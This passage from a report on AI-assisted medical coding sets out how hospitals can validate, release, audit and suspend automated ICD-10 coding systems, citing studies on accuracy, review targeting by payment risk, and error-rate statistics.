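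An outpatient claim also needs a code for the level of the visit, which sets much of the payment. A claim can therefore be open to dispute even if the system gets every diagnosis right. When Nassar and colleagues had an expert recode 117 real visits, the expert disagreed with the professional coder on 65 of them (56%).

The choice of eligible visits matters as much as the choice of model. A hospital cannot safely use a program's own output to decide that a visit is simple, because if the program misses an injury code, its list contains no injury and the visit looks simple. The hospital should define eligibility by facts it knows before coding starts, such as the clinic, the type of visit, the patient's age and the length of the record.

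#### Which encounters people should still read

Low confidence is the obvious signal for sending a case to a person, but it may be a poor one. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated review of PLM-ICD's codes for MIMIC-IV stays. Their risk score weights each wrong or missing code by the payments for the stays in which that code usually appears. Reviewing 20% of stays lowered the total risk score by these amounts:

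| How the reviewers' cases were chosen | Reduction in risk score |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.0% |
| Lowest model confidence | 19.7% |
| Highest estimated payment risk | 43.2% |
| Highest payment risk, reviewers leave 30% of errors uncorrected | 30.2% |

The score only roughly predicts changes in payment. When the researchers removed 20 chosen codes from the stays that had them, only six of them ever changed the American payment group. The simulated reviewers also never introduced errors. Payment risk still looks like a better guide than confidence, but a hospital that reviews only expensive stays will see few of the bills that are too low.

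#### Full autonomy for hospital stays

Hospitals can now buy software that codes inpatient stays autonomously. Pennic (2026), in *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI*, reports that a product launched in October codes a stay in under 90 seconds. Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. The systems that Motzfeldt and colleagues tested almost never coded a whole MDACE stay correctly. They argue for tools that assist coders, as do Yuan and colleagues. Both papers used older models, so their scores don't show how well a product launched in late 2026 performs. The vendor should provide results on the hospital's own records.

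Motzfeldt and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act may class automated coding as high-risk where it helps decide who is eligible for public healthcare. A hospital that no longer employs coders has nobody to take over if the system has to stop.

### A release procedure

The steps below apply to any use of a system. Assisted coding can begin after the fifth step, and unreviewed coding only after the seventh.

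1. Write down the scope: the settings and visit types, the documents the system will receive, the edition of the code set and the exact model version. The contract should oblige the vendor to announce any change of model in advance.

2. Run the local test set described earlier and score the system by code group. Score a second human coder on the same notes, and compare payments as well as codes.

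3. Put the validity and rule checks between the system and everything else, so that no invalid code can reach a claim and a person looks at each apparent breach.

4. Set a rule for each code group, using the lower end of the 95% interval. A system that finds 190 of 200 codes has a recall of 0.95 with a lower limit of 0.91. With 19 of 20, the lower limit is only 0.76, so the group has not passed.

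5. Run the system silently on live encounters for at least a month. Coders work as usual without seeing its output, and a senior coder reviews the differences. The silent run can expose faults that a prepared test set hides, such as a pathology report that arrives after the system has finished. Dai and colleagues' best model scored 0.78 at its home hospital and 0.64 at the second, where clinicians spread the relevant details over different parts of the summary.

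6. Start with assisted coding, and pick encounters at random to be coded without suggestions. Randomising each encounter avoids the problem in the Taiwanese trial, where manual and assisted work fell in different months. Test the reviewers too. Give them past records with known errors planted in the suggestions, and count how many they reject and how many missing codes they find.

7. Audit a random sample blind. The auditor codes each record from scratch, without knowing what went on the claim or whether a person or the system produced it. This finds missing codes as well as extra ones. If 15 of 300 encounters have an error, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

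8. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every new model, changed prompt or annual code update, with extra test notes for the codes that changed. Dai and colleagues' models never returned Z86.16, a personal history of COVID-19, because it was not in their training data, and a national change of code version ended the trial early.

The fourth step can have four results:

| Local result for a code group | What the hospital does |
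|---|---|
| Precision and recall match the second human coder's | Allows the group in unreviewed visits |
| Precision matches but recall is lower | Shows the suggestions and has coders search for this group separately |
| Precision is lower | Shows a suggestion only with a quotation from the note |
| Too few codes to tell | Leaves the group to coders |

The hospital should allow a visit type to go unreviewed only if all the groups common in that type pass.

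#### Where the limits come from

Few of the limits in such a procedure are based on direct evidence from coding. The hospital should record which limits are its own choices, so that it can change them when it has data.

| Limit | Suggested value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid codes on claims | None | Evidence: a lookup in the right edition finds them all |
| Time to judge a suggestion | Less than precision × lookup time | Arithmetic on the site's own timings |
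| Reviewers' rejection rate before choosing longer lists | About 86% | Arithmetic on one invented pair of settings |
| Accuracy before unreviewed use | No worse than a second coder | Judgement, applied to a measured figure |
| Share of stays for targeted review | 10% to 20% | One simulation |
| Random audit | 300 encounters a quarter | Sampling arithmetic; the margin is judgement |
| Length of the silent run | One month | Judgement |

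#### When to stop

The hospital should agree on its stopping conditions before release, when nobody yet depends on the system. It should suspend unreviewed coding if any of these happens:

- An invalid code reaches a claim, which means that the checks have failed.
- The audited error rate is clearly higher than the coders' rate on similar visits.
- Payment errors run mostly in one direction. If overpayments and underpayments were equally likely, 15 or more of 20 errors would fall on the same side only about 4% of the time.
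- The rate of a code that affects payment doubles within a quarter, with no matching change in tests or treatment.
- The vendor changes the model, or a new code edition takes effect, before the retest is complete.

The doubling rule is a judgement, and a small clinic may need a looser one because its rates vary more by chance. In assisted coding, the equivalent warning sign is a reviewer who accepts nearly every suggestion, including the planted errors. The hospital can then withdraw suggestions for that code group and have people assign those codes from the record.

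When the hospital stops the system, coders take over new encounters, and the hospital reviews the claims sent since the last clean audit, starting with those that contain the faulty code. It repays what it owes and tells anyone who uses its data which dates were affected. The system can return to use once it passes the silent run again.
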